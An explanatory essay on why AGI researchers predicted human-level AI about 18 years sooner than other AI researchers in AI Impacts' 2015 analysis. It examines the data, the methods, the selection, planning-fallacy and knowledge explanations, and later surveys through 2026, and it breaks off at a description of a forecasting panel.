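# AI Impacts on Why AGI Researchers Predict Human-Level AI Sooner Than Other Experts

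## What AI Impacts found in 2015, and how

In May 2015, Katja Grace's *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* compared public forecasts, made since 2000 by several groups of people, of when AI would match human abilities. One group worked directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people do. The median forecast from these AGI researchers was about 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. AGI researchers might be too optimistic about their own project, they might know more, or they might have entered the subfield because they already thought human-level AI was near. Grace did not think her data could distinguish between these explanations.

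The expert view on AI that newspapers and funders cite usually mixes predictions from the two groups, and Grace pointed out that the proportion of each could alone move the median predicted date by around two decades.

Grace and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, started AI Impacts in 2014. The project grew out of an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes by structured argument, and turned to AI when its founders saw how little anyone had written about the subject. Grace (2015) explained in *The AI Impacts Blog* that dates matter because a society with seven years to prepare for human-level AI is in a very different position from one with seventy. AI Impacts is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI staff helped rebuild the site with a donation given for that purpose (MIRI, *An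 improved “AI Impacts” website*, 2015). MIRI had also paid for the collection of predictions that Grace used.

AI Impacts (2014) uses "human-level AI" to mean, roughly, AI that can reproduce everything a human can do. This definition leaves much open, including cost. A machine that does a person's work for ten billion dollars a year is human-level in one sense, but too expensive to replace an employee. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines a "timeline" as an expectation about how long such AI will take to arrive. "Optimistic" means expecting it early, so a researcher who expects human-level AI in 2030 counts as an optimist even if they expect it to be a catastrophe.

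The forecasters did not share a definition of human-level AI. Two weeks after the post, Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, wrote that some meant near-perfect replicas of people, others meant software that could undercut a human worker without resembling one, and some required consciousness. If AGI researchers tended to picture an easier target than other experts did, part of the 18-year gap comes from different definitions. Grace listed checking what the experts meant as work still to be done.

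### From 95 predictions to 65

The data began with a literature search by Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. They gathered 257 predictions about AI dating back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave some date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong released those 95 online in *AI timeline prediction data* and invited readers to interpret them.

The first analysis was Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single "median" date. If someone gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if someone named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He did not adjust dates that were for partial or superintelligent AI. He and Sotala concluded that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts.

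*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) later showed that this conclusion rested on a spreadsheet mistake, and both men agreed. The public data had no column for who was an expert. It did have one for predictions that relied on "expert authority", which describes how someone argued, and the 62 entries under that label matched the 62 "experts" in the paper. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison. So the 2012 result is no reason to doubt that groups of forecasters differ. AI Impacts did not use the "expert authority" column for its own grouping.

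AI Impacts had edited the collection by then, and its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* lists the changes. AI Impacts removed summary results of large surveys that the original had recorded as individual forecasts. It also removed duplicates, entries that did not seem to concern general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and it added some predictions it knew of. The dataset had 65 predictions at last count. Removing the repeats matters most for comparing groups, because a few prolific forecasters would otherwise have too much weight.

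AI Impacts also cut entries because of bias in how they had been recorded. AI Impacts (2015) gives two examples. Kurzweil had a bet with Kapor over whether a computer would pass the Turing test (a test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation) by 2029. The collection counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. In the second example, someone had apparently asked a group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never. The collection recorded the "within 70 years" answers as forecasts of 70 years and left out the rest. Recorded that way, almost any group would seem to predict whatever year the questioner chose.

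The edits changed the overall results only slightly. On Armstrong's single-date reading, the mean went from 2040 to 2046 and the median stayed at 2030. Those figures cover the whole collection, so they don't show how the cuts affected the gap between AGI researchers and the rest.

### Turning a statement into a year

For its own comparison, AI Impacts reread every statement instead of using Armstrong's dates, and recorded one or both of two years for each. The "minimum probable year" (minPY) is the earliest year by which the statement implies human-level AI is more likely than not to exist. The "maximum improbable year" (maxIY) is the latest year at which the statement implies human-level AI is still less likely than not to exist.

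Someone who predicts that AI will arrive in about 2045 gets a minPY and a maxIY of 2045. Someone who disagrees that we will have human-level AI in 2050 gets a maxIY of 2050 and no minPY, though they may well think 2065 is also too early. Someone who says AI will obviously exist before 3000AD gets a minPY of 3000, surely centuries later than they had in mind.

As the last example shows, a minPY can be later than the date a person has in mind, because it depends on what they were discussing as well as what they believe. If a person thinks AI will probably exist by 2020, and an interviewer asks only about 2060, a "yes" is recorded as 2060. AI Impacts therefore treats its curves as upper bounds, with the true 50% dates falling earlier. A firm sceptic who only ever said "not by 2050" has no minPY and is left out of the group comparison. If more of these sceptics worked in ordinary AI than in AGI,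 which seems likely, the real gap between the groups could be wider than the measured one.

This method avoids a weakness in Armstrong's rules, which could assign dates half a century apart to "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years", though most speakers probably mean much the same thing by both. The choice of method shifts the median of all 65 predictions by a few years, from 2030 under Armstrong's rules to 2033 for maxIY and 2037 for minPY.

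### The four groups

AI Impacts then sorted the forecasters into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else. Most AI researchers at the time worked on narrow abilities, and AI Impacts counted as AGI researchers the few who "specifically focus on creating human-level agents". That description comes from *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion guide from September 2014 with an early version of the same comparison.

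Grace called the sorting quick and imprecise. It relied mostly on what "Paul" knew about the fields and the people, plus some Googling. Grace does not give his surname, but he is almost certainly Paul Christiano, the site's only other author that January and the only Paul AI Impacts lists among its past contributors. He did not think he had looked at the dates before assigning the labels, but he probably knew some of them already.

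That is a real weakness with groups this small. An observer may classify a computer scientist as an AGI researcher because they talk about human-level AI arriving by 2030, in which case the label partly depends on the prediction. Grace raised the same suspicion about the futurists, whom Paul may have identified by how confidently they spoke about futuristic technology. She did not extend it to the AGI group, but nothing in the procedure rules out the problem there.

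For statements made since 2000, the results were these:

| Group | Statements | Median minPY |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 or 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The futurists' median differs by a year between two of AI Impacts' pages. The median for "others" differs far more, from 2101 in the summary of the groups to 2062 in the comparison of the same people with survey respondents. A median of six scattered guesses can be expected to vary about this much. Both groups are too small to support strong conclusions. Only the comparison between AGI and other AI researchers has more than a dozen people on each side.

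The gap between the two groups was much wider among later forecasts than among earlier ones, which the medians don't show. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* ordered each group's forecasts from earliest to latest and compared those at the same rank. The difference was about five years among the most optimistic and grew to at least 60 years toward the other end. The groups therefore differed most in whether they included people who thought human-level AI might take a century. About 85% of AGI researchers gave a date earlier than the median AI researcher's.

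### How firm the gap is

Eighty-five per cent of 13 people is 11 people. If AGI researchers were no different from their colleagues, each would have an even chance of predicting a date before the AI median, and the 13 could fall on either side of it in 2^13 = 8,192 equally likely ways. In 78 of those ways exactly 11 people fall before the median, in 13 ways exactly 12 do, and in one way all 13 do. The chance of 11 or more falling before it would therefore be 92 in 8,192, or about 1.1%.

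This overstates the evidence, because it treats 2051 as fixed when it is the median of only 16 statements and could easily have fallen elsewhere. A fairer test is to shuffle all 29 statements at random and count how often at least 11 of the 13 AGI statements come before the median of the 16 AI statements. That median lies between the eighth and ninth AI statements. The chance is about 3% if the AGI statements must come before the eighth, and about 6% if they must only come before the ninth. The gap is probably more than luck, but a sceptic could reasonably want more data.

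Even those figures are calculated as if the forecasters made up their minds separately, and many did not. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), found that three clusters account for about 70% of the individual forecasts in the collection: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The first cluster mostly predates 2000, but the other two do not. People who read and argue with one another share reasons and errors, so 29 statements carry less information than 29 independent opinions would.

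The sample is also not random, because it consists largely of people who chose to announce a date. Such people tend to give earlier dates than people who are asked in surveys. AI Impacts very roughly estimated that this shifts the median by less than a decade. The effect would make both groups' predictions earlier, so it would not by itself produce a gap between them unless it were stronger among AGI researchers.

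A more specific worry is that the comparison uses calendar dates, although the statements span at least 12 years. A prediction of "in 25 years" means 2026 if made in 2001, but 2037 if made in 2012. If the AGI researchers in the collection mostly made their predictions earlier than the others, that alone could explain a good part of the 18-year difference. AI Impacts acknowledged that it had not checked whether they did.

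A partial check appeared a year later in a comment by Armstrong, which Grace printed with her correction of the 2012 paper. He counted the years from each statement to its predicted date, which removes the problem. The AGI researchers also expected human-level AI sooner by this measure. Of them, 54% placed it 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers, and 8% placed it more than 75 years away, compared with 23% of the others. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". His percentages for the other AI researchers cannot come from 16 people (they fit 22), so he must have included some statements from before 2000.

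## Three explanations for the gap, and why the data cannot separate them

Grace's three explanations have different implications for whom to believe. If AGI researchers know something that others have yet to learn, a forecaster should give their predictions the most weight. If they entered the subfield because they already expected human-level AI soon, or if they underestimate how long their own work will take, a forecaster should trust their dates less, or at least correct them first. Grace notes that selection and over-optimism might call for different corrections. All three explanations could also be true at once, and she finds it hard to imagine that selection plays no part.

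### Selection

A researcher who expects human-level AI in twenty years has more reason to try building it than a colleague who expects it in two hundred. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* models a person's timeline as depending partly on what they know about AI and partly on factors such as general optimism and their understanding of technological history. If those other factors influence who enters AGI research, people in the field will tend to predict earlier dates for reasons unrelated to their expertise.

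This can happen even if every member of the group is reasonable. Suppose 100 equally well-informed AI researchers each make an honest estimate with some random error. Their estimates fall one per year from 2020 to 2119, so the median is about 2070. If 10 of the 25 whose estimates are before 2045 go into AGI, and only 3 of the other 75 do, the 13 AGI researchers have a median of about 2036 and the other 87 have a median of about 2075.

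The groups are now almost 40 years apart, though nobody has changed their mind. Most of the distortion is in the small AGI group, whose median is 34 years earlier than that of the full hundred, while the median of the rest is only 5 years later. AI Impacts similarly reasons that most of the bias in the real field should be among AGI researchers, because far more people work outside AGI than in it.

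Sorting biases a forecast only if the forecaster hears from some groups out of proportion to their size. AGI researchers are a small group, but they made nearly half of the AI researchers' recent statements in AI Impacts' collection. In the constructed example, a sample with that mix would have a median of about 2053, 17 years too early. Surveys were also skewed toward these researchers. Of those AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and around half targeted AGI researchers in particular.

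Random error causes the sorting in this example. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, a forum essay, reaches the same result without any error. In its example, perfectly rational experts share the same starting assumptions and values but happen to come across different evidence. Each chooses the field where research seems most valuable, and a field seems more valuable to those who accept more of its premises. Each field therefore fills with people whose evidence happened to favour it.

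One commenter objected that Aumann's agreement theorem rules out this sorting argument. Under the theorem, rational people with the same starting assumptions cannot go on disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge. The essay's author replied that the experts would have to tell each other every belief faster than any of them could form new ones. Real researchers come nowhere near that, so the objection fails. The sorting argument also implies that ignoring AGI researchers would be a mistake, because they have real evidence, though it is one-sided. The best estimate would combine it with whatever evidence kept other people out of the field.

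AI Impacts applies the selection argument only to predictions that rest on personal judgement, because an explicit procedure that others could check would give the same date whoever ran it. Most forecasts of human-level AI, however, depend heavily on judgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites AI Impacts when it warns that selection may give optimistic researchers too much weight.

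### Optimism about one's own project

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even while knowing that similar projects have usually run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. When the interviewer asked them to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days on average, still a week too short. In a later experiment, students who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about their plans for the task and seldom about how earlier tasks had gone.

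Most people are unrealistic about their own projects, but this would affect only some people's AGI forecasts. A researcher who expects their own AGI project to succeed by 2035 must also expect human-level AI to exist by 2035. If a computer vision researcher is just as unrealistic about their next system, that doesn't directly affect when they expect AGI.

The planning fallacy shortens predicted waits, so the simplest model multiplies every wait by some fraction. The other AI researchers' median date is 2051, which is 36 years after 2015. Halving that wait gives 2033, exactly the AGI median. This match is very weak evidence for the planning fallacy, because some fraction will always turn one median into the other, and nobody measured this one. The thesis students predicted about 61% of the time they needed, which would give 2037. The forecasters also made their predictions in different years,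 so 2015 is an arbitrary starting point. Counting from 2008, the two waits are 43 and 25 years, and the fraction is 58%.

Predicting when a thesis will be finished also differs from predicting AGI, because the students were near the end of a task and knew the remaining steps, while AGI researchers did not know what steps remained. Technology forecasts are a closer comparison. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) studied two Delphi exercises from Germany and Austria, in which organisers questioned a panel of experts over several rounds. The more highly experts rated their own knowledge, the more optimistic they were. Among those with top ratings, people in business were more optimistic than people in academia or administration, which suggests that personal involvement matters as well as knowledge. However, the bias was strongest for the least pioneering innovations,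 so it may be weaker for something as new as AGI.

Selection can also produce optimism about one's own project. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) showed that rational people with different prior beliefs tend to overestimate their own chances of success. Someone who picks the approach they think most likely to work is more likely to pick one they overrate than one they underrate. An AGI researcher may therefore have chosen their project because they overrated it.

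### Better knowledge

The AGI researchers may also have been right that human-level AI was near, and seen it before others because they were closest to the work. Other AI researchers would be partly informed, so Grace would expect their predicted dates to fall between those of AGI researchers and those of the public. The medians do fall in that order, but selection would produce the same order because AI researchers also chose their field.

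The futurists' median prediction was slightly earlier than the AGI researchers', though most futurists presumably had neither inside knowledge of AGI research nor an AGI project to be optimistic about. They were interested in the future of technology, a subject likely to attract people who expect a lot from it. This favours selection only slightly, because the group was tiny and its labels were doubtful.

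Working on AI may not make someone good at forecasting its progress. In the discussion under *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, one participant doubted that people who are good at baking cakes are also good at predicting the future of the cake industry. Another agreed about cakes but thought AI researchers had important information that other people lacked.

If the gap is not a bias, AI Impacts notes, one group has extra information, and it would be worth finding out what it is. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers-advice nonprofit, argues against entirely dismissing the leaders of today's AI companies, because they can see more of the next generation of systems than anyone else. Grace did not identify anything comparable that AGI researchers knew in 2015.

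### The shape of the curves

Grace considered whether the full spread of dates might distinguish the explanations, since the medians could not. She pictured each group's predictions as a curve showing what fraction of its members expected human-level AI by each year. If the planning fallacy explained the gap, the AGI curve might look like the AI curve with every wait shortened by the same fraction. If selection explained it, the AGI curve would look like the early part of the AI curve, or like the whole curve with extra weight on its early part. If AGI researchers had better knowledge, they might avoid dates that seemed plausible to everyone else, or their predictions might fall in a narrower range. She concluded that all of these possibilities would produce similar graphs and that all roughly fitted the data.

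If each of the hundred imaginary researchers halves their wait, counted from 2020, their estimates run evenly from 2020 to 2069. If instead only the half with the earlier estimates enter AGI, the estimates in AGI also run evenly from 2020 to 2069. Well-informed researchers who had ruled out everything after 2069 could produce the same curve, so in this example no amount of data on dates alone could tell the three explanations apart.

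Halving would also explain why the real gap was so much wider among the later forecasts, since it takes 5 years off a wait of 10 and 60 off a wait of 120. Selection would explain it too, because it would remove most of the people with very late dates. The 2014 reading-group post had already described the AGI predictions as looking like the most optimistic half of the AI predictions.

The explanations differ in the earliest dates they can account for. Selection alone cannot produce dates in the AGI group that nobody in the wider field predicts, whereas over-optimism or new information can. But in groups this small, the earliest few dates depend too much on chance to show which explanation is right.

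Predictions from the same people before and after they entered the subfield would help more. If selection alone explained the gap, their dates would have been early before they joined. If working on AGI made them over-optimistic, their dates would have moved earlier afterwards. New knowledge would also move their dates earlier, but other researchers' dates should then follow as the information spread. AI Impacts' collection is little use for this comparison because its editors removed repeat predictions.

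### How large the bias could be

On its page about selection, AI Impacts goes further than Grace's post and concludes that selection probably does bias AGI researchers' dates, but probably by no more than the differences between groups. That would make the bias at most about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. AI Impacts set this limit because it saw several plausible reasons for AGI researchers to give earlier dates, including wishful thinking and the planning fallacy, and few reasons for them to give later ones.

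AI Impacts allowed that expertise could make predicted dates either earlier or later, which weakens this limit. Suppose people who work on AGI learn how hard it is, and this moves their predicted dates 10 years later. Selection would then have to move those dates 28 years earlier to leave a gap of 18 years.

The limit is even less useful for judging how wrong AGI researchers are overall, because it is relative to other AI researchers, who may also be wrong. AGI researchers would be 28 years too early if the others were 10 years too early, but only 8 years too early if the others were 10 years too late.

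Grace had defended a similar limit in the reading group. She disagreed with Muehlhauser, who thought selection made expert surveys of little use. She expected the bias to be a few decades at most, and because its direction was known, she thought the surveys could still set a bound. If AI experts gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2022, the true chance was probably no higher than that.

A participant asked why the bias could not be larger, pointing out that expert physicists such as Lord Kelvin had declared human flight impossible. One insight can make a distant technology imminent, so the true chance might be higher than the experts thought. Grace replied that AGI researchers should be strongly selected for optimism, yet their predictions differed from those of less selected groups by only a few decades. This is a fair argument about the size of selection bias, but it does not answer the objection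 about flight, because comparing two groups cannot reveal a mistake that both make.

Another participant believed that many informed outsiders gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving this century. Grace agreed that the outsiders this participant knew might be better evidence than the six "others" in the dataset, if the participant knew their opinions in an unbiased way. Still, she doubted that choosing AI over other careers selected for optimism about AGI as strongly as choosing to work on AGI within AI did. She therefore did not expect the gap between outsiders and AI researchers to be much larger than the gap between AI researchers and AGI researchers.

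There are good reasons to think that people outside AGI research can predict human-level AI too late. The reading-group post cites the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who thought that past failures had made AI researchers anxious to stay respectable, which could make them predict later dates. *Overconfident Pessimism*, another forum essay, suggests that scientists treat "not for fifty years" as healthy scepticism, though it is as bold a claim as "within ten years". Its best example, Wilbur Wright, was an insider. He told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew two years later. According to the essay, he could not see how to solve the problem and took this as a sign that the solution was far away.

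Buehler and colleagues found the same tendency in people judging someone else's work. Students expected to finish a computer assignment in 5.5 days and took 6.8, while observers who read about them predicted 8.5. The observers' overestimate therefore accounted for more than half of the three-day difference between the two groups' predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that the public and AI experts had both expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred.

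Both groups could also share an error in the other direction. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, discussed a small, informal survey by the economist Robin Hanson, who asked researchers how far their subfields had come in twenty years. They typically answered 5 or 10% of the remaining distance to human-level AI, with little sign of acceleration. At that pace, human-level AI would take centuries, yet researchers who gave a date directly put it thirty or forty years away. Grace suggested that the direct question might lead people to think about their plans instead of past progress, as in the planning fallacy. She also suggested that Hanson's sample was too small, or that his respondents had tended to agree with him. An attempt to repeat the exercise in a 2016 survey did not appear to find such long timelines, according to AI Impacts, so the case for a shared error this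 large is weak.

### Who speaks in public

All of these comparisons use predictions that people chose to announce. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates reach the public more often. People tend to say what they think others do not already believe, which favours very early dates but also very late ones. People who expect human-level AI in ten years are more worried or excited about it than people who expect it in a hundred, so they talk about it more. Publishers probably also prefer more alarming books.

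Early dates can also dominate a collection of predictions without anyone preferring them. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and someone collecting predictions will record their dates. The others will have no reason to bring it up, so the collector will miss their later dates.

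Surveys should be less affected by this, because answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and people mostly decide whether to take part before they see the questions. AI Impacts therefore estimated the effect by comparing surveys with public statements from similar kinds of people. In three of seven comparisons, the survey median fell within the range of the statements. In the other four, it was 2 years earlier in one and 7, 11 and 23 years later in the rest. AI Impacts describes the difference as about a decade on one page and less than a decade on another. Counting the three matches as zero gives an average of between five and six years. The real difference may be larger, because the minPY of a public statement can be too late.

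Publication bias probably did not create the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. For other AI researchers, the dates predicted in surveys were 11 years later than those in public statements. For AGI researchers, they were 2 years earlier in one comparison and 7 years later in the other. If anything, the urge to announce early dates seems to have affected the other AI researchers more, which would have narrowed the gap. The evidence is weak, partly because one set of interviews counts as both a survey and a public statement.

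Sceptics may also decline to answer surveys. When Müller and Bostrom (2014) surveyed several groups of experts for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, one conference speaker refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called talk of imminent superintelligence misguided. To check whether sceptics were staying silent, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents from a conference on the theory of AI and a list of highly cited AI researchers, and pressed them by email. The three who answered all expected human-level AI earlier than their group's average, though one expected it later than the group's median. If sceptics were staying silent, we would expect later predictions from these people, but the other 25 still did not reply.

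## Whether the gap appears in other surveys, up to 2026

Asking AGI researchers and other AI researchers the same question at the same time removes two of the weaknesses in Grace's comparison, but few surveys have done this. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), last updated in January 2024, lists 20 surveys on the timing of human-level AI, and most of them have a single median for all participants. One poll, from 2012–13, allows a fairly direct comparison. Later surveys offer only rough substitutes, because AGI researchers stopped being a small, separate group.

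### The Kruel interviews

Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts, starting in 2011 and probably finishing in 2012. He asked by what year they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), 20 people answered in full, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2035.

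Kruel's interviews probably supplied much of the data in which Grace found the gap, so they are not a separate check on it. The MIRI dataset includes 27 of Kruel's interviewees, of whom AI Impacts classed 10 as AGI researchers and 13 as other AI researchers. As many as 23 of the 29 statements in Grace's comparison may therefore come from his interviews.

This overlap slightly strengthens her result, because Kruel's interviewees all answered nearly the same question within about two years. If most of the 29 statements are theirs, differences in definition or date probably explain little of the 18-year gap. However, Kruel's target was easier than full human-level AI, since it left out physical work and most other occupations. The gap may therefore partly reflect different views about when AI will match scientists and engineers.

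### The Müller–Bostrom poll

Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012–13 is a more independent check. They asked four groups when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gives these results:

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median date for a 50% chance |
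|---|---|---|---|
| People at two AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |

The AGI group's median was ten years earlier than the medians of the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, who mostly worked on ordinary technical AI. This is about half the gap in the 2015 data. The poll may understate the difference, because not everyone at an AGI conference builds AGI, and Müller and Bostrom counted people in every group they belonged to.

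AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives 2040 as the 50% date for the most-cited authors, which would leave no gap between them and the AGI group. Müller and Bostrom's paper gives 2050, which is almost certainly right. AI Impacts' 10%, 50% and 90% dates for the most-cited authors are 2022, 2040 and 2075, exactly the same as its dates for all four groups combined, so someone probably copied the wrong row. The paper's dates are 2024, 2050 and 2070. The same error appears in AI Impacts' list of surveys.

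The combined median of 2040 is also the AGI group's median. People from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies, far more than their share of the field, partly because they were much more likely to reply than the Greek researchers. Quoting 2040 as the expert view therefore gives heavy weight to one small subfield, as Grace warned.

At the 10% level the groups hardly differed. The Greek researchers gave the earliest date, 2020, and the AGI group gave 2022. At the 90% level the AGI group gave 2065 and the Greek researchers 2093. Similarly, in the 2015 data the groups differed little among early forecasts and much more among late ones. The most-cited authors fit this pattern less well, since their 90% date was only five years later than the AGI group's.

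The mean 50% dates were quite different from the medians, at 2073 for the AGI group and 2072 for the most-cited authors. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, so a few very distant dates can shift a mean by decades, which makes the median the better measure here. Both measures exclude the seven people across all groups who answered "never" at the 50% level.

The groups disagreed about more than dates. Almost half of the AGI group (46%) but none of the most-cited authors thought whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) might be among the most useful routes to HLMI. The AGI group also gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of HLMI, compared with 50% from the most-cited authors. Presumably few people at the AGI conferences worked on brain emulation, so optimism about their own projects doesn't easily explain their view of it. Their answers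 fit better with the idea that the conferences attracted people who already expected a lot from AI.

In two earlier polls, the result depended on which AGI enthusiasts answered. Müller and Bostrom report that 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference gave 2040 as the median date for a machine that passes the Turing test. In 2011, 35 people at an Oxford conference with a partly overlapping audience gave 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. The most-cited AI authors also gave 2050 two years later. If two similar audiences can differ by ten years, partly because of the wording, a ten-year gap between the AGI group and everyone else is modest evidence.

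A 2006 conference at Dartmouth College drew a broader range of AI researchers, along with students and some theorists. About four in five of the 123 respondents thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do so. These answers can't be compared directly with the much earlier dates predicted at the AGI conferences because the definitions differ. A machine could pass a conversation test long before it could simulate every aspect of intelligence.

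### Outsiders who gave the earliest dates

In the 2015 data, people outside AI and futurism gave the latest dates, but in 2017 the AI researcher Toby Walsh found that non-experts gave the earliest. According to AI Impacts' summary of his survey, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2039 among 548 non-experts, 2061 among 200 AI experts and 2065 among 101 robotics experts. The non-experts also gave the earliest dates for a 10% chance and a 90% chance.

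Walsh's groups were far larger than the six "others" in the MIRI dataset, so his result deserves more weight. It is hard to reconcile with any account in which dates simply get earlier as people get closer to AI research. The AI experts' dates were 22 years later than the non-experts', although better knowledge and selection should both have made them earlier.

Either explanation could still be right. Working on AI may teach people how hard it is and so lead them to predict later dates, and this effect could outweigh selection. The non-experts may also have been unusual, since people who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than average. Walsh's survey had no separate AGI group, so it is not direct evidence about the gap between AGI researchers and their colleagues. But it does make the order of the other groups in 2015 poor support for any of the three explanations.

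### Published AI researchers

Some of the largest technology companies now say they aim to build AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) names OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic among those trying to build general human-level or transformative AI. A researcher who improves a language model at one of these companies may be working on AGI whether or not they use the term. The nearest equivalent today to the 2015 comparison is therefore to compare staff at such companies, and people who work on AI safety, with the much larger group who publish AI research.

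AI Impacts has surveyed that larger group three times, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey, which appears to be the latest, went to people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them replied. AI Impacts defines HLMI as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while Müller and Bostrom's definition required only that machines could do most professions as well as a typical person. The gap between their AGI group's 2040 and the 2061 that AI Impacts found in 2016 therefore reflects different definitions of HLMI as well as different respondents.

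The date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 13-year shift between the last two surveys happened in little more than a year. Two other surveys of researchers had medians of 2074 (in 2018) and 2059 (in 2019), according to AI Impacts. A forecaster who compares groups surveyed even a year or two apart could easily mistake a change in everyone's opinion for a gap between the groups.

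The wording of the question made an even larger difference. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. The 50% date for this "full automation of labor" was 2136 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time, yet in 2023 the dates were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possible reason is that, before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to name one they thought would be among the last to be automated.

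For the same milestone, half the respondents gave the years by which it would reach certain probabilities, and the other half gave its probability for certain years. In 2023, the first half predicted HLMI in 17 years and the second half in 34. That 17-year difference, between randomly chosen halves of one population, is almost as large as Grace's gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. Surveys with different question formats could therefore show a gap of this size even between groups with the same views.

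Only 15% of the researchers who received the 2023 survey answered it, so Grace and colleagues checked whether enthusiasts had been more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, and offered $50 to attract people who didn't care much about it. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so people promoting a cause are unlikely to have made up most of the sample.

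The team also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to answer. If industry researchers expect HLMI sooner, the survey's forecast is somewhat later than that of the field as a whole. The effect is probably small, because most of the characteristics the team checked were not significantly linked to people's answers. The main exception for dates was that people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

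This gives some reason to doubt that working in industry is enough to make people predict early dates. But many companies in industry do not plan to build AGI, and Grace and colleagues do not report separate dates for employees of those that do.

### AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risks, surveyed the people due to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045.

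This is 14 years earlier than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, but the surveys used different definitions. The summit defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Much of that wording matches AI Impacts' question about occupations, for which the researchers' date was 2116, a gap of 83 years. The real gap is probably much closer to 14 years, because AI Impacts asked about every occupation, and the last few jobs could take far longer to automate than the first 90%. The researchers also answered more than two years before the summit's attendees, and many would probably give earlier dates now. So the safety leaders almost certainly expect AGI sooner than published researchers do, but nobody can say by how many years.

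Readers of the results soon objected that the sample was subject to selection bias. Someone who thinks AGI is very far off has less reason to treat AI safety as urgent, so is less likely to make a career of it. One reader added that people who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would not come to a meeting on existential risk. Another thought the invitations favoured one set of views within AI safety. The organisers accepted that a self-selected group would lean towards concern about existential risk.

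The objection is sound, and it also helps answer the 2015 question. Most safety leaders are not trying to build AGI, and many would be relieved if it took longer, so the planning fallacy doesn't explain their early dates well. Selection or better knowledge could explain those dates, and either would be consistent with the narrow spread of their answers.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel survey that regularly asks AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists about AI, along with members of the public and "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines a superforecaster as someone who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public site for mainly geopolitical forecasts. Most qualified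 through the tournament. They were chosen for their general forecasting record, not for their views on AI.

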